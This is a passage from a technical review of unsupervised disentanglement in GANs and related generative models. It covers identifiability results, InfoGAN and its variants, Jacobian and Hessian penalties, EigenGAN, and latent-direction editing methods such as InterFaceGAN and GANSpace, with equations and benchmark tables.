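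Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, weaken the condition by requiring the changes that different factors make to the image to be orthogonal but allowing them to differ in size. Suppose increasing smile by one unit moves the image by a distance of 1, and increasing age by one unit moves it by 3 in an orthogonal direction. After the 45° rotation, the inner product of the changes due to $u_1$ and $u_2$ is (9 − 1)/2 = 4, so they are no longer orthogonal and the condition excludes the rotated generator. If both factors moved the image equally far, the inner product would be 0 and the condition would allow the rotated generator. This exception is one reason their first result still allows at most one Gaussian factor.

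Their second result drops the assumption that the factors are independent. Instead, it requires each factor to have a bounded range and every combination of values to be possible, however rare. Age and glasses can then be correlated, but the condition fails if a combination, such as men with long hair, never occurs. Both results also assume smoothness and that any interaction between factors already shows when they vary one at a time.

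Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows, which are invertible generative networks, on simulated data with three, six or nine factors. All of them fitted the data, but those trained without the orthogonality penalty failed to recover the factors. With the penalty, the networks often recovered the factors almost perfectly, even when the factors were dependent. However, the simulated data were constructed so that the factors had orthogonal influences, an assumption that is doubtful for faces. Smiling and ageing both deepen the lines around the eyes, so their effects overlap in the pixels. Simon and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the impossibility claim, partly by treating orthogonal influence as part of what makes something a concept. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues still stands, since it concerns arbitrary generators.

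The generator can be restricted in other ways. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) treats orthogonality as one of a broader family of conditions on how factors act, which hold under many latent distributions. Kong and colleagues rely on causal minimality, the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data. In their setting, this means a graph of concepts with few links. For example, they treat "bicycle" as a concept that selects compatible arrangements of wheels, frame and handlebars. They prove component-wise identifiability if the graph is sparse enough and several other conditions hold. Sparsity counts against a mixed code because such a code generally needs more links. But they applied the theory to text-to-image diffusion models, so the evidence doesn't concern GANs, and the text adds information beyond the images.

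In *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, Cunningham (2026) looks for factors at each point rather than one set that holds everywhere. The method takes a probability density for the data and a metric, which is a rule for measuring small distances at each point. It then uses the second derivatives of the log density, with a correction for curvature, to find directions in which the data vary independently at each point. For a standard Gaussian with ordinary distances, those derivatives are the same in all directions and the curvature is zero, so the method cannot choose between directions and the rotation problem returns. In other cases, the answer depends on the metric, which can come from an existing encoder. Cunningham tested the method only on problems with a known density, metric and set of sources.

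### What training itself prefers

The argument also implicitly assumes that training does not favor any of the generators that fit equally well, but VAE training does. A standard VAE encoder maps each image to a narrow Gaussian distribution over codes, whose axes must be parallel to the coordinate axes. Rotating the code tilts these distributions, which changes the loss unless they are round. When Simon and colleagues removed this restriction from a β-VAE without changing the rest of the objective, the DCI disentanglement score, averaged over ten seeds, fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites. Runs varied widely around the first average (±0.30), but all five scores in the study fell on both data sets.

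A basic GAN has no such clouds. If the weights of its first layer start as independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance, a rotated set of starting weights is as likely as the original, and plain gradient descent preserves the rotation throughout training. Adam, the usual training algorithm, breaks this symmetry by adjusting each weight separately, but there is no obvious reason why this would align the coordinates of z with factors such as smile or age. Individual coordinates are therefore unlikely to be interpretable unless the loss treats them differently from other directions. This reasoning doesn't apply to the inner layers, where a non-linear function acts on each feature map separately, so rotating the filters generally changes what the network can compute.

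There is also direct evidence that GAN training has a useful inductive bias. Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on Shapes3D with extra information that guaranteed either consistency or restrictiveness for a single factor, but not both. The two properties were still strongly correlated. The guarantee can't explain this, so they attribute it to inductive bias, but they don't explain why that bias works so well. Because the models received extra information about one factor, the result doesn't show that a GAN trained on images alone would find that factor.

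### Where a person chooses the result

A method can use no labels during training and still depend on them when someone picks the best run. Locatello and colleagues looked for a way to pick good models without labels, but found no clear relation between disentanglement and reconstruction error or other quantities available without labels. They also chose the best settings by one score on one data set and compared the resulting models with randomly chosen ones, counting ties as wins. With a new seed but the same score and data set, the chosen settings won 80.7% of the time. They won 59.3% of the time on a different data set, and 54.9% when both the data set and the score were different, which is little better than a coin toss. A paper that reports its best run therefore shows that a good model exists, but a user without labels may be unable to find it.

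Researchers make the other choice before training, when they adopt an assumption that excludes the rotated generator. They decide which photographs form a pair, or that pixel distance is the right measure of change. These choices can be reasonable, and they take far less work than labelling every image. But they have to match the factors that people care about, and a low GAN loss is not evidence that they do.

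People can also choose factors after training, by looking through many directions and keeping the ones they can name. Even the "true" factors in the test by Horan and colleagues were chosen this way. GANSpace, which applies principal component analysis to W, produced candidate directions, and people selected the ones that changed pose, gender or fur colour.

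## Latent codes trained to carry one factor each

One can train a generator so that each coordinate of its latent code controls one factor, instead of searching a finished generator for useful directions. Several methods attempt this without labels by adding a term to the GAN loss or a constraint to the generator. Locatello and colleagues proved that images alone can't determine the factors, so the result depends on whether the added term or constraint suits the factors in the data.

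### InfoGAN

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, split the generator's input into noise z and a code c, whose components are independent. For handwritten digits, c consisted of a choice among ten categories and two numbers between −1 and 1. The ordinary GAN loss allows the generator to ignore c, so they added a reward for the mutual information between c and the image x = G(z, c):

$$I(c;x) = H(c) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(c \mid x)\big]$$

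H(c) is the uncertainty about the code before one sees the image, and it is a constant once the programmer has chosen how to draw c. P(c|x) is the true probability of a code given an image, which nobody can compute for a neural generator. InfoGAN therefore trains an auxiliary network Q to predict the code from the image. For any Q,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(c \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

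The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. Dropping it leaves a lower bound on the mutual information, which goes into the training objective with a weight λ:

$$L_I = \mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c \mid x)\big] + H(c) \le I(c;x), \qquad \min_{G,Q}\max_D\; V - \lambda L_I$$

Training Q requires no labels, because the program samples c itself and can check Q's predictions against it. Q shares nearly all its layers with the discriminator, so it adds little computation. With ten equally likely categories, H(c) = ln 10 ≈ 2.30. If Q always gave the true category a probability of 0.5, the bound would be 2.30 − 0.69 = 1.61. The bound reaches 2.30 only when Q always gives the true category a probability of 1.

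On MNIST's handwritten digits, the bound quickly reached 2.30. Changing the category usually changed the digit, and once the team had matched each category to a digit, Q classified digits with an error of 5%. One of the two numbers controlled the digit's slant and the other its width. Both still had sensible effects at −2 and 2, outside the range used in training. However, the team already knew that there are ten digits when it chose to use ten categories.

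The results on rendered faces and chairs are harder to judge. On faces, InfoGAN had five continuous codes and learned separate ones for the horizontal turn of the head, its vertical tilt, the lighting and the width of the face. On chairs, it learned codes for rotation and width, although the same value of the rotation code produced different angles for different types of chair. For each factor, Chen and colleagues show whichever of five random runs looked most like earlier supervised results. They also used separate settings for most factors. On chairs, for example, the weight on the continuous code was 10 for rotation and 0.05 for width. The pictures therefore show that InfoGAN can capture each factor, but not that a single run captures them all.

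### Why the code can be readable but entangled

A high bound means Q can recover the code from the image, which is possible even if every coordinate affects several factors. Suppose half the faces in a data set smile, half wear glasses, and the two are independent. The code consists of two random bits, $c_1$ and $c_2$. One generator uses $c_1$ for the smile and $c_2$ for the glasses. A second generator also uses $c_1$ for the smile, but adds glasses whenever $c_1$ and $c_2$ differ. Both produce the four kinds of face equally often, and Q can recover the two bits from any image, so the mutual information is at its maximum of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. But in the second generator, changing $c_1$ changes both the smile and the glasses.

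*InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality* (Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues, 2019) describes a further problem with continuous codes. Such a code can carry unlimited information, so the bound grows without limit if Q is allowed to predict an ever narrower range of values. Chen and colleagues avoided this by fixing the width of Q's prediction for each coordinate. When Lin and colleagues gave Q a full covariance matrix instead, training became unstable and ended early. The fixed width keeps the loss finite, but a generator with entangled factors still reaches the best possible loss if Q can recover every coordinate exactly.

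### InfoGAN-CR

Lin and colleagues added a second task, which they call a contrastive regulariser. The program picks a coordinate i at random and generates two images that share the value of $c_i$ but draw every other coordinate separately. Another network, H, predicts i from the pair. The generator and H both train to make this prediction succeed, which rewards the generator for giving each coordinate an effect that H can tell apart from the others.

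Training starts with easy pairs, in which every coordinate that isn't shared must differ by at least 1.9 between the two images, on a scale from −1 to 1. Training later drops this requirement. This schedule raised the disentanglement score substantially. The InfoGAN term was still necessary, since preliminary runs without it did poorly.

If H were perfect, the regulariser would not favour disentangled generators. Suppose a generator mixes its factors, but H can still compute each image's continuous code exactly. H could then compare the codes of the two images and identify the coordinate they share, so the mixed generator would get the best possible score. The improvement in practice must come from what real networks learn easily. H can probably detect that two shapes have the same size more easily than that they share some complicated mixture of size and rotation.

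Lin and colleagues also report two tests that existing methods failed. One used teapots in every possible 3D orientation, where rotations about different axes interfere with one another. The other used an object's polar coordinates (its angle and distance from the centre) as the intended factors. Horizontal and vertical position describe the same locations equally well, so it's debatable whether a network that misses the polar coordinates has made a mistake.

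### Choosing a model by agreement

The same paper proposes ModelCentrality, a way to choose a good model without labels. It assumes that well-disentangled models resemble one another, while bad models differ even among themselves. For every pair of models i and j, the method generates images with model j, passes them to model i's encoder, and computes the FactorVAE score as if model j's codes were the true factors. It averages the scores from both directions to measure how similar the two models are, then picks the model with the highest average similarity to all the others.

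Among 76 InfoGAN-CR models trained on dSprites, ModelCentrality's agreement score correlated strongly with scores based on the true factors. The model it selected had a FactorVAE score of 0.92, compared with 0.86 and 0.84 for the models selected by two versions of UDR, an earlier method that also compares models with one another. This is a much better result than Locatello and colleagues got with other label-free criteria. But ModelCentrality can fail if most models in the pool mix the same two factors in the same way, because those models will resemble one another and so score highly.

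### IB-GAN

InfoGAN only rewards information, while *IB-GAN* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also penalises it, following the information bottleneck principle that a good representation keeps what is useful and discards the rest. The method predates this copy of the paper, which has a 2021 copyright line, and Lin and colleagues cite a 2018 version.

In IB-GAN, the input z first goes through a small network that produces a Gaussian distribution with a mean and spread that depend on z. The program draws an intermediate code r from this distribution, and the generator makes the image from r. The image can't contain more information about z than r does, which gives an upper limit:

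$$I(z;x) \le I(z;r) \le \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(e(r \mid z)\,\|\,m(r)\big)\big]$$

Here e is the distribution of r for a given z, and m is a standard Gaussian. The training loss includes the right-hand side, weighted by β, alongside InfoGAN's lower bound. The objective reduces to InfoGAN's when β is 0, and r carries no information about z if β is too large. Between these extremes, the loss penalizes the generator for every coordinate of r that it uses. On dSprites, the generator began using the coordinates at different points in training.

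The upper limit can't prevent every kind of mixing. If the spread of r is the same in all coordinates, rotating r mixes the coordinates but leaves the KL term unchanged, as in a VAE with isotropic code distributions.

### Scores on dSprites

Lin et al. and Jeon et al. both tested their methods on dSprites, whose images vary in shape, size, rotation, and x and y position. The table also includes FactorVAE, a VAE variant from the paper that introduced the FactorVAE score. Higher scores are better, and a dash means the team gives no value.

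| Model | FactorVAE score (Lin and colleagues) | DCI disentanglement (Lin and colleagues) | MIG (Lin and colleagues) | FactorVAE score (Jeon and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | – | – | – | 0.40 |
| VAE | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| β-VAE | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| FactorVAE, penalty weight 40 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| InfoGAN | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
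| InfoGAN with stabilised training | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.22 | – |
| IB-GAN | 0.80 | 0.67 | – | 0.80 |
| InfoGAN-CR | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.37 | – |
| InfoGAN-CR with ModelCentrality | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.45 | – |

The largest improvement over InfoGAN came from making its training more stable. Lin and colleagues took the implementation that had scored 0.59, limited how sharply the discriminator's output could change, and gave the generator and discriminator different learning rates, which raised the score to 0.82. InfoGAN's poor reputation was therefore largely due to unstable training. Adding the contrastive regulariser raised the score by another 0.06.

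InfoGAN-CR clearly leads on the FactorVAE score, but without ModelCentrality it is slightly behind FactorVAE on DCI and MIG. The FactorVAE score may favour InfoGAN-CR because it resembles the regulariser's task, as both involve identifying which factor stayed fixed. The 0.88 is an average over 50 runs, while the 0.92 is from one selected model, so part of the difference is due to selection.

The baselines also differ: β-TCVAE scores 0.62 in one comparison and 0.79 in the other, a bigger gap than the one between InfoGAN-CR and FactorVAE. Except in the ModelCentrality row, researchers tuned these GANs using scores computed from the true factors. Jeon and colleagues searched for the best β between 0 and 1 and reported the result at β = 0.141.

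IB-GAN maintained image quality. On CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, Jeon and colleagues report an FID (lower is better) of 7.4 for IB-GAN, 8.4 for an ordinary GAN, 9.3 for InfoGAN, and between 109.7 and 131.0 for the four VAEs.

### The Hessian Penalty

Mutual information depends on whether one can recover the code, whatever the code does to the image. Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020), in *The Hessian Penalty*, instead restrict how the image changes. For a single output of the generator, such as the brightness of one pixel, the Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives:

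$$H_{ij} = \partial_j\big(\partial_i G\big)$$

Here $\partial_i$ means the derivative with respect to $z_i$. The inner derivative measures how a small change in $z_i$ affects $G$. If $H_{ij} = 0$, that effect doesn't depend on $z_j$. For example, $G = z_1 + z_2$ has $H_{12} = 0$, and a step in $z_1$ always adds the same amount. For $G = z_1 z_2$, $H_{12} = 1$, and the effect of $z_1$ depends on the value of $z_2$. If the off-diagonal entries are zero everywhere, $G$ is a sum of functions that each depend on one coordinate. The penalty is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries.

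Computing the full matrix for every output would be slow, but random signs give an estimate. Let every entry of v be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then

$$v^\top H v = \sum_i H_{ii} + \sum_{i \ne j} H_{ij} v_i v_j$$

The first sum has no signs in it because $v_i^2 = 1$. Only the off-diagonal entries make the result vary from one v to the next, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}_v\big(v^\top H v\big) = 2\sum_{i \ne j} H_{ij}^2$$

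Each value of $v^\top H v$ comes from three images, or from three sets of feature maps:

$$v^\top H v \approx \frac{G(z + \epsilon v) - 2G(z) + G(z - \epsilon v)}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad \epsilon = 0.1$$

Two sign vectors are usually enough. This takes five evaluations of the generator, because both vectors share G(z) and each needs two more. The generator outputs many values per image, and the method takes the largest penalty among them.

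Peebles and colleagues tested this on ProGAN, a predecessor of StyleGAN, using 12 latent coordinates and applying the penalty to the outputs of the first ten convolutions. One data set combined 50,000 photographs and 50,000 line drawings of shoes. After fine-tuning with the penalty, a single coordinate switched between drawings and photographs, consistently at 0. The other data sets came from CLEVR, a family of rendered scenes with simple objects. In CLEVR-Simple, one object varies in colour, shape and two position coordinates. Half of the 12 latent coordinates became nearly inactive on this data set. The share of pixel Hessians whose largest entry was on the diagonal rose from 69% to 86%, so the penalty had its intended mathematical effect.

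But a zero penalty doesn't guarantee separate factors. If the image were a linear function of z, all second derivatives would be zero and would stay zero after any rotation of z. A generator that ignores z also has zero penalty. In CLEVR-Complex, which has two objects with independent colours, one coordinate of the trained generator changed the colour of both. Peebles and colleagues also found that when they applied the penalty only to early layers, the generator could lower it substantially with no visible effect on disentanglement.

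The penalty can also be nonzero for factors that are already separate. Suppose an image shows a blurred disc on a black background, with brightness b and horizontal position s, so that the value at pixel p is b·f(p − s), where f describes the shape of the disc. Ideally, one coordinate would control brightness and another would control position. But the effect of brightness on a pixel depends on the disc's position, so the mixed second derivative with respect to b and s isn't zero at the disc's edges.

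### Orthogonal effects with OroJaR

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation*, propose a penalty, OroJaR, that considers all the outputs of a layer together. Let $J_i = \partial G / \partial z_i$ be the list of changes that a small step in $z_i$ makes to all outputs. The penalty at each layer is

$$\sum_{i \ne j} \big(J_i^\top J_j\big)^2$$

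OroJaR's penalty is zero if the effects of every pair of coordinates are orthogonal. In the disc example, moving the disc to the right brightens one edge and darkens the other, while raising b brightens both. The products of these two changes at each pixel sum to zero over the image, so OroJaR does not penalize this code, although the Hessian Penalty does. The sign trick works here too, with $J^\top J$ in place of H, and it needs only first differences, G(z + εv) − G(z).

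Wei and colleagues compared the two penalties on the same data. They report path length, FID and variation predictability (VP), which measures how well one can tell from a pair of images which latent coordinate changed. Higher is better for VP, and lower is better for the other two.

| Method | Path length: shoes / CLEVR-Simple / CLEVR-Complex | FID: shoes / CLEVR-Simple / CLEVR-Complex | VP: shoes / CLEVR-Simple / CLEVR-Complex |
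|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 3154.1 / 64.5 / 84.4 | 10.8 / 3.8 / 5.5 | 15.5 / 27.2 / 25.5 |
| InfoGAN | 2952.2 / 56.2 / 83.9 | 10.4 / 2.9 / 4.2 | 15.6 / 28.7 / 27.9 |
| Hessian Penalty | 554.1 / 39.7 / 74.7 | 17.3 / 6.1 / 7.1 | 28.6 / 71.3 / 42.9 |
| OroJaR | 236.7 / 6.7 / 10.4 | 16.1 / 4.9 / 10.7 | 32.3 / 76.9 / 48.8 |

Both penalties raise VP on all three data sets, but both also worsen the FID, which OroJaR nearly doubles on CLEVR-Complex. InfoGAN has a better FID than ProGAN but hardly any advantage in VP, which fits the argument that a code can be recoverable without being disentangled. The very short paths under OroJaR are weaker evidence of disentanglement, because making all effects smaller lowers both the penalty and the path length.

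On dSprites, Wei and colleagues used a small GAN with six latent coordinates. With the Hessian Penalty, rotation stayed mixed with position, and size stayed mixed with shape. OroJaR separated all five factors and left the sixth coordinate inactive. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the Hessian Penalty treating each output separately, which works badly when several factors affect the same pixels. The evidence is mainly a comparison of example images, though OroJaR also had the highest VP.

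Simon and colleagues also used orthogonality as the condition in their theory, and the exception for factors that change the image equally strongly applies here too. Suppose the positions of a round disc form a round Gaussian cloud. Coordinates along the two diagonals then satisfy OroJaR just as well as horizontal and vertical coordinates. This symmetry is lost if the positions fill a square evenly, as in dSprites, so the artificial data may make the task easier.

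StyleGAN2's ordinary training includes a related term, path length regularisation. As Wei and colleagues note, it encourages the coordinates to have effects that are orthogonal and equal in size, whereas OroJaR leaves their sizes free. Requiring equal sizes is worse for disentanglement because, like local isometry, it allows every rotation of the coordinates. The term may make movement through W smoother and more even, but it doesn't encourage a single coordinate of W to control age or glasses.

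### EigenGAN

He, Kan and Shan (2021), in *EigenGAN*, build the separation into the generator's architecture. Their generator for 256×256 images has six layers, each of which doubles the resolution. Every layer i receives its own latent vector $z_i$ of six Gaussian numbers and adds the following to its feature maps, after a simple convolution:

$$\phi_i = U_i L_i z_i + \mu_i$$

The six columns of $U_i$ are learned patterns, each the size of the whole stack of feature maps. The loss term $\|U_i^\top U_i - I\|^2$ keeps them orthogonal and of length 1. The diagonal matrix $L_i$ sets each pattern's strength, and $\mu_i$ is a learned constant. The generator has 36 controls in total, plus a separate noise input at the start for the variation they miss. The discriminator and its loss don't need to change.

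To support the design, He and colleagues prove that if the generator is a single linear layer, the best-fitting columns of U are the principal components of the data, the orthogonal directions in which the data vary most. But principal components do not always separate factors. If age and glasses have equal variance and are positively correlated, the principal components are age plus glasses and age minus glasses, which are orthogonal but each mix the two factors.

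On CelebA, the layers nearest the output mostly learned simple properties, such as overall hue and hair colour, while earlier layers learned pose and gender. He and colleagues also found the mixing of factors mainly in the early layers. One control in the first layer added facial hair when moved one way and a hat when moved the other. A control in the second layer changed both the side on which the hair fell and the orientation of the background texture. The patterns are orthogonal in both cases, but this only limits how the controls relate to one another, so one pattern can still contain two factors.

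He and colleagues used a classifier to estimate what fraction of the information about a named attribute each control carries. The gender control carried 57% of the information about gender, but also 14% of the information about eyeglasses and 12% about smiling. The eyeglasses control carried 33% of the information about eyeglasses, and the smiling control carried 55% about smiling. For comparison, the researchers applied SeFa, which finds latent directions in a generator after training. Its best directions carried 49% for gender, 49% for eyeglasses and 52% for smiling, so building the controls into training had no consistent advantage on these attributes over finding them afterwards.

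## Directions in the latent space of a trained generator

Instead of training a generator to have separate controls, one can take a finished generator and search its latent space for directions that do the same job. An edit moves the latent vector along a direction n, usually of length 1:

$$z' = z + \alpha n$$

The number α sets the strength of the edit, and a negative α reverses it. People who edit images this way assume that moving along a straight line changes one attribute and leaves the others alone, whichever image they start from. In the simplest version, the score s that a classifier would give the image for that attribute is a linear function of the latent vector:

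$$s = \lambda\,(n \cdot z)$$

A step of α then raises s by λα in every image. By the rotation argument, the GAN loss alone doesn't guarantee that such lines exist, so only experiments can show whether a trained generator has them.

### Arithmetic on latent vectors

The early evidence came from simple sums. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced DCGAN, a convolutional GAN that turned 100 random numbers into a 64×64 image. They borrowed an idea from research on word vectors, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". After training on about 350,000 faces from the web, they picked generated faces that showed a given concept, averaged their latent vectors and computed sums such as

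$$z_{\text{smiling woman}} - z_{\text{neutral woman}} + z_{\text{neutral man}}$$

Radford and colleagues took the average latent vector for smiling women, subtracted the average for neutral women, and added the average for neutral men. The generator turned the result into an image of a smiling man. The difference between the first two averages is a latent direction for smiling. The same arithmetic on pixels gave a noisy overlap of faces because the features didn't line up. Radford and colleagues also made a "turn" vector from averaged examples of faces looking left and right, and adding it gradually to random latent vectors reliably turned the heads.

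Sums of latent vectors were unstable with a single example per concept, but worked when each concept's vector was the average of three examples. Averaging reduces the influence of other differences between two particular women. The length of the vectors may also matter. If each coordinate has variance σ², a sum of three independent vectors has variance 3σ² per coordinate, which puts it further from the centre than almost any vector the generator received in training. Averaging three examples per concept brings the variance of the sum back to σ².

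*GANspection* (2019) repeated the arithmetic for smiles and hair on ProGAN. Both papers present their results as example images that people judged by eye. These images show that the arithmetic can work, but not how often it fails or how much else in the face changes.

### Fitting a direction to labels

In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) proposed InterFaceGAN, which finds a latent direction for an attribute chosen in advance. They applied it to a ProGAN trained on celebrity photographs.

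1. They trained a network on labelled photographs to predict pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses.
2. They generated 500,000 faces and used this network to score each of them.
3. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
4. On 70% of these, they fitted a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of latent vectors with a flat boundary. The unit vector perpendicular to the boundary is the latent direction n.
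5. To edit a face, they added αn to its latent vector.

The boundary passes close to the origin, so n·z is roughly the distance from a face's latent code z to the boundary, and its sign shows which side the face is on. Moving z along n is the shortest way across the boundary.

| Accuracy of the boundary in ProGAN's Z (%) | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 held-out faces with extreme scores | 100.0 | 96.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 95.6 |
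| The 480,000 faces outside the extreme groups | 90.3 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 80.1 |

The drop in the lower row is partly due to faces with no clear label, such as middle-aged ones. The 80.1% for eyeglasses is less impressive than it looks because, as Shen and colleagues note, glasses are rare in this generator's output. If fewer than a fifth of the faces wear them, answering "no glasses" every time would score higher.

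*InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a longer study of the method, applied it to both latent spaces of the first StyleGAN, Z and W. Boundaries in both spaces separated the extreme faces well. On the full set, boundaries in W did much better than those in Z, and also better than those in ProGAN's Z. This agrees with the linear separability scores that Karras and colleagues obtained with a similar test.

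An accurate boundary shows that the latent vector predicts an attribute, but an edit also has to change it. Zhou (2021), in *Interpreting Generative Adversarial Networks for Interactive Image Generation*, describes HiGAN, a related method for pictures of scenes, which adds a check for this. It fits about a hundred boundaries, moves K latent vectors along each normal, and computes

$$\Delta a = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(F(G(z_k + n)) - F(G(z_k)),\ 0\big)$$

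where F is the attribute predictor. HiGAN keeps the boundaries with high values. The formula replaces decreases with zero, so a direction that adds trees to half the scenes and removes them from the other half could still score well.

Directions can also control image quality, which is not usually listed as a factor of variation. Shen and colleagues labelled 4,000 malformed faces by hand and fitted a boundary for image quality in the latent space. Moving latent codes along the boundary's normal repaired some of the faces.

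### The correction for correlated attributes

Edits along these directions also change other attributes. On 2,000 ProGAN faces, moving along the glasses direction raised the predictor's score for glasses by 0.24, but it raised the score for "male" even more, by 0.37, and the score for age by 0.19.

The linear model explains where such leaks come from. Suppose the latent vector is Gaussian, with independent coordinates of variance 1, and two attributes have the unit normals $n_1$ and $n_2$. The covariance of their positions relative to the two boundaries is

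$$\mathbb{E}\big[(n_1 \cdot z)(n_2 \cdot z)\big] = n_1^\top\, \mathbb{E}[z z^\top]\, n_2 = n_1 \cdot n_2$$

Both positions have variance 1, so their correlation equals $n_1 \cdot n_2$, the cosine of the angle between the normals. If older people wear glasses more often in the photographs and the generator reproduces this, the normals for age and glasses can't be perpendicular. Measurements on ProGAN are consistent with this. The cosine was 0.38 for age and glasses, 0.49 for age and gender, and 0.52 for gender and glasses, and the corresponding correlations between the attribute scores of generated faces were 0.35, 0.42 and 0.47.

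The model also roughly predicts the size of the leaks. A step along the age direction raised the age score by 0.50, so a step of the same length along the glasses direction should raise the age score by 0.50 × 0.38 = 0.19, which matches the measured value. For all six leaks among age, gender and glasses, the prediction is within 0.07 of the measurement.

To prevent a leak, Shen and colleagues subtract from $n_1$ just enough of $n_2$ to make the result perpendicular to $n_2$. Let the new direction be $d = n_1 - c\,n_2$. Since $n_2$ has length 1, the condition $d \cdot n_2 = 0$ gives $c = n_1 \cdot n_2$, so

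$$d = n_1 - (n_1 \cdot n_2)\, n_2$$

Suppose $n_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$ is the direction for glasses and $n_2 = (1, 0)$ the direction for age. Their product is 0.8, so a step of length 1 along $n_1$ raises glasses by 1 and age by 0.8. The corrected direction is

$$d = (0.8,\ 0.6) - 0.8 \times (1,\ 0) = (0,\ 0.6)$$

Adding d leaves age unchanged and raises glasses by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Raising glasses by 1 requires moving a distance of about 1.67 in this direction, compared with 1 along $n_1$. The longer move tends to take the latent vector further from the centre, which is consistent with young people with glasses being rare in the photographs. With the measured cosine of 0.38, the distance is only 8% longer than along $n_1$.

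The projection removes the part of the glasses direction that age predicts. In the example, $d \cdot z$ equals the glasses position minus 0.8 times the age position, which leaves the part of glasses uncorrelated with age. Removing the age-related part is right if the classifier had partly been using wrinkles to recognise glasses. But if the generator only draws glasses properly on older faces, the removed part contributed to drawing them, and the corrected edit will be weak. The correlation is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at the edited faces. If the two attributes always occur together, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the same vector and the projection leaves nothing.

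Making a face older without adding glasses requires the opposite correction, $n_2 - 0.8\,n_1 = (0.36, -0.48)$. The cosine between this vector and d is −0.8. So in this model, the directions that change two correlated attributes separately are not perpendicular, and a method that only returns perpendicular directions can't find both.

To hold several attributes fixed, Shen and colleagues subtract from the edit direction its projection onto the plane spanned by those attributes' normals. By the cosines above, the glasses direction keeps 84% of its length after its projection onto the age and gender plane is removed, so 512 dimensions are enough for this correction. In their example images, the uncorrected edit adds glasses but also changes age and gender, while the corrected edit mostly adds only glasses. In one of them, the hair blends into the background.

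### Perpendicular directions that still leak

In StyleGAN's W, nearly all the fitted normals are already perpendicular to one another, so under the linear model editing one attribute shouldn't change the others, but some edits do. Moving along the age direction in W raised the age score by 0.54 and hardly changed gender (0.03), but raised glasses by 0.20. Shen and colleagues say that StyleGAN learned an age direction that includes glasses yet is almost orthogonal to the glasses direction. The projection therefore subtracts almost nothing, and they had to apply the correction in Z, where it did separate the two attributes.

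The linear model must therefore be wrong somewhere in W. Shen and colleagues suggest that W has a more complicated distribution than a Gaussian and that linear classifiers may not find accurate boundaries there. If so, the angle between two normals is a poor measure of disentanglement, and the change in the images must be measured instead.

Even so, W usually works better for large edits. Turning a head far to one side also changed the skin colour in Z, but not in W. Shen and colleagues used a face recognition network to measure how much an edit changed a person's identity, from 0 for no change to 1. Ageing a face scored 0.47 in Z and 0.28 in W, and adding glasses scored 0.49 in Z and 0.37 in W. Pose was an exception, scoring 0.41 in Z and 0.46 in W.

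### Principal components of W

InterFaceGAN only finds directions for attributes that someone has a classifier for. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, looked for directions without labels, using principal component analysis (PCA). For StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, they drew a million latent vectors z, computed the corresponding w vectors and took their principal components. These components form the columns of a matrix V, and an edit is

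$$w' = w + Vx$$

where each entry of x is a slider that starts at zero. The computation took about two minutes on a desktop computer.

BigGAN, a large generator for the object classes of ImageNet, has no W space, and the Gaussian distribution of its z has no preferred directions. Härkönen and colleagues therefore applied PCA to the output of its first linear layer. Let $x_j$ be the coordinate of sample j on component k. They found a matching direction in Z by minimising

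$$\sum_j \left\| u_k\, x_j - z_j \right\|^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad u_k = \frac{\sum_j x_j z_j}{\sum_j x_j^2}$$

This direction is a weighted sum of latent vectors, with positive weights for samples that have a high coordinate and negative weights for samples that have a low one.

In every model they examined, large changes in viewpoint and layout were confined to the first 20 components. Later components changed appearance and detail. In a test on cats, they held the first eight coordinates fixed and drew the other 504 at random. The pose and camera angle stayed roughly constant while the cat and the background changed. Randomizing the first eight and fixing the rest changed the pose and kept the appearance. Eight randomly chosen directions did not separate pose from appearance in this way. The leading components have the largest variance, so they would have a bigger effect than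 random directions, but variance alone doesn't explain why pose separates from appearance.

Single components often mix attributes. On faces, the second component turns the head and changes gender, but applying it only to the first three layers leaves a fairly pure head turn. Similarly, the eleventh component controls hair colour when applied to two of the later layers. Many useful edits therefore combine a component with a range of layers. With 18 layers there are 171 possible ranges, so 512 components give 87,552 candidate edits. A person has to find the useful ones by moving sliders, then name those worth keeping.

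Härkönen and colleagues found that the principal coordinates of StyleGAN2's latent space W are almost independent. Each had an entropy between 6.9 and 8.7 bits, while the mutual information between any two was at most 0.3 bits. The second component still mixes pose with gender.

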